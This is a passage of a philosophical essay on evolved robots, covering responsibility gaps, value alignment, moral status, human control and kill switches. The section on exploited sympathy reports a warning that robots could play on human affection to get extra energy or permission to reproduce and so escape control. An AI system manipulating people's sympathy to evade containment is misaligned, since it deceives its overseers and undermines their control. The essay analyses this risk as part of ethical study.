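Another critic grants that robots have supervised agency but denies that they collaborate. Acting together requires a shared intention, so two people who happen to walk side by side are not going for a walk together. On the philosopher Michael Bratman's account, two people share an intention when each intends that *they* do it, their plans fit together, and both know all this. A self-driving car needs no such intention, because it only has to drive to the destination while the passenger uses it to get there.

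On this view a robot is both an agent and an instrument. People use agents as instruments when they ride horses or work with police dogs, and familiar duties apply. A police dog's trainer must prepare it properly and tell its handler about the risks, and the handler must protect bystanders. The bank robbery is also a case of this kind, because the adult uses the child as an instrument.

The objection is persuasive for evolved robots. A robot with the intelligence of an insect may deliver stone without representing the manager, let alone a joint project. The comparison with working animals also suits evolved robots better than it suits cars, because people breed dogs by selection too. A breeder doesn't design a puppy, but must still choose carefully which dogs to mate and check that the offspring are safe for their intended work.

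Little changes for robots in a reproduction centre, since the same five questions apply after an accident with an instrument. The difference is greater when control fails. If responsibility rests on collaboration, it is unclear what remains of it once the robots stop serving human goals. On the instrument view, the user still has to answer for the decision to use something risky. That view is also limited, because after several generations in the wild the robots are no longer anyone's instruments. Only the original decision to make or release them then connects people to the harm.

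### Nyholm's later writing on responsibility

Nyholm returned to the problem in a chapter on responsibility gaps and value alignment for Placani and Broadhead's *Risk and Responsibility in Context* (2024). The chapter opens with two cases in which it is unclear who deserves the credit or the blame. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one, though none of its developers could have beaten him or understood its strategy. In 2018 an experimental Uber car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, after its software had classified her as a road sign, a bicycle and a person in turn.

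Nyholm distinguishes four kinds of responsibility gap. People may be unable to find anyone to blame for a past harm or to credit with a past success. It may also be nobody's job to prevent a future harm or to bring about a future good. Nyholm suggests that value alignment, the task of making AI systems fit human values, interests and goals, may be an example of the last kind. The corresponding task in robot evolution is to choose a selection criterion that covers what people care about, and to revise it as the robots change. An operator contracted only to keep dangerous robots inside the centre would not have a duty to do this.

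Nyholm is less confident in the chapter than in the 2017 paper. He now describes his earlier solution, and a similar one by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, as most plausible when read as an idealisation that may be hard to apply to real cases. This brings his position closer to that of the critic who pointed to people with no shared collaboration, and to the cautious wording of the 2021 paper.

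Nyholm (2026), *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, is a philosophical introduction that again discusses responsibility, along with control and value alignment. The argument that applies most directly to evolved robots is in Nyholm (2025), *The Future of Human Responsibility*, which argues that people have different incentives regarding praise and blame, and that the conditions for deserving them also differ. For example, a company would gladly take credit for an excellent digging arm that appeared in the fortieth generation, and would be tempted to call a dangerous one bad luck. But failing to test the robots can be enough to deserve blame for the dangerous arm, while merely letting evolution run may earn little praise for the excellent one.

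## Whether evolved robots could have moral status

Most of "Robot Evolution: Ethical Concerns" is about protecting people from robots, but near the end Eiben and colleagues ask whether robots might need protection from people. This is a question about moral status, which something has if it deserves moral consideration for its own sake. Philosophers call anything with moral status a moral patient. For example, people should treat a dog carefully because the dog itself can be hurt, whereas the reason to be careful with a borrowed car is that its owner would mind the damage.

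Eiben and colleagues give two grounds for giving evolved robots moral consideration. The first is that the robots can reproduce, which the authors describe as the crucial difference in biology between life and non-life, and that they move and use energy as living things do. The second is that they come from an evolutionary process and not only from human design. The authors apply both grounds to the robot population, which they suggest treating as a species, and the protection they have in mind would also cover its evolution.

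### From feeling to obligation

The authors argue cautiously that if people generally start to "feel" that the robots are forms of life, this could entail "some perceived moral obligations", like those people may feel towards whales, dolphins, dogs and cats. This is a prediction about human psychology, and it could come true even if nobody owed the robots anything.

A real obligation requires a further premise. The premise could be that widely shared feelings, or the relationships they belong to, create obligations. It could also be that the feelings are evidence of some feature that deserves consideration, which would then have to be identified. Eiben and colleagues point to life, but their examples of whales, dolphins, dogs and cats don't show that life is the relevant feature, because these animals are also sentient, meaning that they can feel pleasure and pain. Grass and yeast also live,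 reproduce and evolve, but few people feel any obligation to them.

Extending moral status from individuals to a species needs a separate argument. A species can't suffer, and conservationists sometimes cull individual animals to save a species. Protecting a robot population would therefore be compatible with scrapping many of its members.

### Four hard cases

A sterile mule can't reproduce, but it can suffer, and beating it is wrong. So reproduction is not necessary for moral status. Eiben and colleagues could reply that they are talking about populations, which would cover a neutered dog or a worker ant. But it wouldn't cover the mule, because each mule has a horse and a donkey as parents, so mules don't form a population that renews itself.

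A virus evolved without human design and reproduces, though only by using a cell's machinery. It meets both grounds about as well as an evolved robot, which also needs outside machinery to turn a genotype into offspring. Yet when vaccination eliminated smallpox, hardly anyone thought that people had wronged the virus. *Analysis of the intrinsic value of life*, an article on synthetic biology, supports this reaction, arguing that humans have no moral obligation to preserve organisms, natural or artificial, that threaten their survival. The virus might still deserve some consideration that the threat outweighs, but people show no more concern for harmless viruses. This suggests that reproducing and evolving are not sufficient for moral status either.

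The Molecubes system of 2005, a stack of motorised cubes, copied itself without variation, so it reproduced but could not evolve. Eiben and colleagues don't say whether reproduction or evolution is enough by itself for moral status. If reproduction is enough, the cubes deserve moral consideration. If a moral patient has to meet both conditions, the cubes don't qualify, but neither do mules, which are almost always sterile. Biology doesn't settle the matter, because no definition of life is universally accepted, as Witkowski and Schwitzgebel (2024) note in *The Ethics of Life as It Could Be*. One definition close to NASA's requires a self-sustained chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution, and a battery-powered robot might not meet it however well it evolved.

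In a simulated population, software robots reproduce, vary and undergo selection. Researchers routinely end such runs without being accused of killing anything. Anyone who accepts the two grounds must either object to ending these runs or explain why a physical body matters. Practical Ethics' *Ethical Biological Naturalism and the Case Against Moral Status for AIs* (2023) holds that no digital computer running a program has moral status, which would exclude the simulated robots. But it would also exclude a physical evolved robot, because its controller runs on a digital processor too.

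### Sentience

Sentience explains why a mule has moral status and the smallpox virus doesn't. Evolution may still matter as evidence of sentience. Pain presumably evolved in animals because it kept them away from injury. Robots selected for lasting a long time in a mine might likewise evolve internal states that make them guard a damaged limb or avoid the place where it was damaged.

Whether those states would feel like anything is a separate question. According to Witkowski and Schwitzgebel, some theories of consciousness imply that artificial systems may already be conscious, while others imply that they never will be. Sentience may be too narrow a standard for moral status. The philosopher David Chalmers imagines a being like Spock who perceives and reasons consciously but feels no pleasure or pain. Such a being arguably still deserves moral consideration.

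Because of this uncertainty, Witkowski and Schwitzgebel recommend that people avoid creating AI systems when it is unclear whether the systems would deserve the same consideration as humans. An engineer can follow this advice when designing a machine, but nobody decides in advance what kind of mind robot evolution will produce, so staff would have to check again as the generations passed.

### A good of one's own

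Biocentrists, who think that all living things deserve moral consideration, set a lower standard. A tree feels nothing, but water is good for it and acid is bad for it. The philosophers John Basl and Ronald Sandler explain this through selection. Moosavi's *The Function Argument for Ascribing Interests* sets out Basl's version, in which something is good for a non-sentient organism if it promotes one of the organism's ends. The organism has an end if selection favoured that end in its ancestors. Roots that absorbed water helped earlier trees leave offspring, so absorbing water is one of a tree's ends.

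Evolved robots fit this account easily, but the results are strange. If selection favoured robots that delivered more stone, then delivering stone is one of their ends, and whatever helps them deliver it is good for them. The robot's good would then be the same as the manager's production target. Basl and Sandler also accept that designers give artifacts ends, so even a kitchen knife has a good of its own on their account. This removes the contrast between evolution and design that Eiben and colleagues rely on.

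Having a good of one's own does not by itself confer moral status. Basl thinks that interests of this kind generally carry no moral weight. He imagines the last woman on Earth deciding whether to shut down her remaining machines before she dies, and concludes that she has no duty to leave them running. Moosavi replies that this intuition fits equally well with the machines having no interests at all. Moosavi also doubts that a history of selection can give anything a good of its own, because clay crystals replicate and can meet the conditions for natural selection, yet nothing seems to benefit a crystal.

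The philosopher Paul Taylor argued that machines lack a good of their own because their goals derive from people, while a living thing's goals are its own. Basl and Sandler object that a sheep bred for human use still has ends of its own. If Taylor is right, robots from a reproduction centre lack a good of their own as long as they pursue a criterion set by people. Robots that escaped and bred in the wild might acquire one, so the robots people can least control would have the best claim to moral consideration.

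Even so, the robots' moral claim on us might be modest. Scheessele's *A Framework for Grounding the Moral Status of Intelligent Machines* gives some current and foreseeable machines about the same moral status as plants and trees, and people cut down trees for ordinary reasons.

Witkowski and Schwitzgebel offer better support for protecting a whole population. People kill bacteria with antibiotics without regret, but they would hesitate to wipe out microbes found on another planet. Scientific curiosity explains part of the hesitation, but Witkowski and Schwitzgebel suggest that it may also be reasonable to value such life for itself, because destroying it would remove something unique and complex from the universe. They suggest that some artificial life might be valuable in the same way. This reasoning applies better to a long robot lineage than to a single robot, which the centre could rebuild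 from its genotype. A sceptic can reply that a cathedral is also unique and complex, and that destroying it would be a great loss but would not wrong the cathedral.

### Existence and relationships

Xenobots are tiny machines made of living frog cells, in shapes designed by an evolutionary algorithm. They can move and heal, and a later version can replicate. In *Consider the xenobot*, Gellers and Hoły-Łuczaj (2026) use them to reopen the question of moral status for intelligent machines. In a conference draft of the article, they bring xenobots into moral consideration solely because xenobots are physical individuals that people can damage or destroy, so they don't have to prove that xenobots are alive. Once xenobots are included, all their capacities count, including those typical of living things. On this view, stopping a xenobot from moving, healing or replicating is wrong unless there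 is a justification.

The argument doesn't depend on living cells, so it would cover evolved robots of plastic and metal. It wouldn't cover simulated ones, since Hoły-Łuczaj holds that digital artifacts have no physical integrity to damage. But even a hammer meets the entry condition, so how an evolved robot should be treated depends almost entirely on how much weight its capacities have against human interests. Gellers and Hoły-Łuczaj leave that question for another occasion.

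Relational accounts base moral status on social relationships rather than on a qualifying property. As Witkowski and Schwitzgebel describe their view, David Gunkel and Mark Coeckelbergh regard moral status as the result of negotiation among social groups, which might one day include artificial members. This comes closest to supplying the premise missing from the 2021 paper, because people's relationships with robots would help to determine what people owe them. It works better for a household robot than for one that digs alone in a mine. *On the moral status of AI entities and robots* (2026) similarly criticises relational accounts for depending on human recognition and excluding AI that isn't social, and also for their potential for exploitation.

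### Warranted concern and exploited sympathy

There is a serious possibility that evolved robots would exploit human feelings, since Eiben and colleagues themselves warn that human affection could help robots escape control. Human emotions evolved for dealing with people and familiar animals, and a robot with appealing eyes or sounds might coax someone into giving it extra energy or letting it reproduce. Later in the paper, they count a general feeling that robots are alive as a reason to protect them.

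This is a tension but not quite a contradiction, because the authors say that consideration for the population goes beyond attachment to individual robots. But the same people would have both responses, and if they spared the robots they liked, they would select for robots that appeal to people.

Selecting robots for their appeal can make observers' concern for them weaker evidence of sentience. Suppose, for example, that 1 percent of robot types are sentient, and that observers feel concern for 90 percent of the sentient types and 10 percent of the others. Concern for a type then raises the probability that it is sentient from 1 percent to about 8 percent. Suppose that after many generations of selection for appeal, observers feel concern for 95 percent of the sentient types and 85 percent of the others. Concern then raises the probability from 1 percent to only about 1.1 percent.

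Robots selected for their appeal could still have moral status. Human affection also shaped dogs, and dogs suffer. But people need evidence that selection for appeal would not have produced anyway. They could cover a robot's eyes, mute its sounds and see whether observers still feel concern based only on what it does. The robots' family tree might show whether whimpering spread because it went with damage or because staff spared the robots that whimpered. A robot that gives up a reward to protect an injured limb when nobody is watching provides better evidence than one that cries in front of its keeper. Biologists studying whether crabs feel pain look for similar behaviour that is more flexible than a reflex.

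These tests assume that moral status depends on the robot's own properties. On a purely relational account, people's bond with a robot gives it moral status, so it is hard to say what would be wrong with sympathy prompted by its big eyes.

Witkowski and Schwitzgebel recommend an "Emotional Alignment Design Policy", under which designers make systems that evoke neither more nor less concern than they deserve. Staff at a reproduction centre could approximate this by not breeding from needlessly endearing robots. But if the robots did become sentient, selecting against pitiful cries might produce robots that suffer without showing it. Some companies might prefer such robots. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel warn that manufacturers who want to dispose of their machines freely have a motive to hide any sign that the machines deserve concern.

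### Nyholm on robots that look human

Nyholm approaches the moral status of robots mainly through what robots symbolise. In 2022 he described a "new control problem", that of identifying when complete control over AI is unambiguously good, as distinct from the old problem that people might lose control of it. His answer depends on who controls what. People often value self-control for its own sake but regard one person's complete control over another as wrong.

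Nyholm grants that a robot with humanlike consciousness and emotions could be a moral person, to whom people would owe the same consideration as to each other, but he is sceptical that such a robot will ever exist. A robot without a mind can still represent a person. Erica, a robot by the Japanese researcher Hiroshi Ishiguro, looks like a human woman, so complete control over Erica can symbolise one person controlling another, even though it doesn't wrong the robot itself.

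Since giving up control might be unsafe, Nyholm recommends avoiding the human form unless there is a strong reason to use it. He thinks there may be such a reason for Kaspar, a therapy robot for autistic children, but not for the humanoid Tesla Bot that Elon Musk announced in 2021. If people make humanlike robots anyway, they could at least control them in a way that shows they find doing so distasteful. Nyholm, Friedman and colleagues (2023) later surveyed the debate in *Social Robots and Society*, where they distinguish having morally relevant properties from imitating or representing them.

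Nyholm says the worry doesn't arise in the same way for robots unlike humans. That includes most evolved robots to date, which are assemblies of legs, bars and modules. By his reasoning, controlling them completely raises little symbolic objection, and selection for work in a mine is unlikely to produce human faces. Robots that lived among people and benefited from their sympathy might be different, because selection could favour human features that no designer had asked for. People would then have to apply Nyholm's advice when choosing which robots reproduce. Animal features would matter less, since Nyholm accepts control over animals. Switching off a doglike robot need not symbolise anything bad, though kicking it might.

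His argument doesn't support protecting a robot population as a species, because it concerns what a robot's appearance and behaviour represent, and a lineage doesn't look like a person.

A critic replied in 2023 that nobody should want complete control. Even a jealous partner doesn't try to decide how often the other person blinks, and an AI system controlled in every detail would lose most of its advantages. People want considerable control, which is often acceptable even over human beings. Employers, teachers and leaders of research projects exercise it within the limits of their roles, and Nyholm has conceded that parents may control small children to some extent. The critic leaves open whether someone who controls a humanlike robot is more like a reasonable employer or a domineering partner.

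The reply is convincing for supervision at work, but a reproduction centre goes much further, since no employer may decide whether staff have children or with whom. If evolved robots were persons, control over their breeding would be among the worst kinds of control, and calling it considerable instead of complete would hardly help. Such control is ordinary practice if the robots are more like farm animals.

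### Switching off or killing

Eiben and colleagues ask whether terminating evolved robots would be switching off a machine or killing a living being, and they recognise that the answer could limit human control. But the kill switch they propose only stops the robots from reproducing, so using it would not kill any robots, though other ways of stopping them have different effects.

| Action | Effect on existing robots | Effect on the population |
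|---|---|---|
| Stop the reproduction centre | None. | Evolution halts but can resume from stored genotypes. |
| Switch off a robot and keep its memory | More like anaesthesia than death, if someone restarts it. | Little, unless most robots stay off. |
| Dismantle a robot and erase its controller | The individual is gone. If it was a sentient moral patient, this was killing. | One member fewer. |
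| Destroy all the robots and their genotypes | Every individual is gone. | Extinction. |

If sentience is what matters, stopping the centre harms no existing robot, and the serious objection is to dismantling robots that can feel. If the population and its evolution deserve protection, as Eiben and colleagues suggest, stopping the centre needs a justification even though no robot is worse off. Storing the robots' genotypes weakens the objection to stopping it, because the species could return, but doesn't remove it entirely, because a genotype doesn't contain what the robots learned during their lives.

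If robots that deserve some moral consideration begin to injure people, protecting the robots conflicts with keeping people safe. The robots' moral status would not rule out stopping them. Gellers and Hoły-Łuczaj give a threat to humans or natural beings as the most obvious reason for stopping a xenobot, and people cull invasive animals that can certainly suffer. Moral status would still affect how the robots should be stopped. Staff should stop production before they dismantle anything, contain the robots if they can, and keep the genotypes. The conflict would be much harder to resolve if the robots had a status close to that of persons, because people may defend themselves against a person who attacks them but may not kill the attacker's harmless relatives.

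Creators may also have special duties. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel compare creators to parents and pet owners, who are responsible for a vulnerable, dependent being. One safeguard in the 2021 paper would deliberately create such dependence by making robots rely on an ingredient whose supply people restrict. If the robots were sentient, withholding the ingredient might be more like starving an animal than turning off a machine.

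Concern for the robots can be a reason to use the kill switch. If staff find signs of pain that they can't explain, they should stop making more robots, according to the advice against creating beings of uncertain moral status. Stopping is easier to justify early, before the robots have anything like sentience and the staff have grown fond of them. An operator could decide in advance which findings would halt production, and leave the decision to halt to people who don't work with the robots every day.
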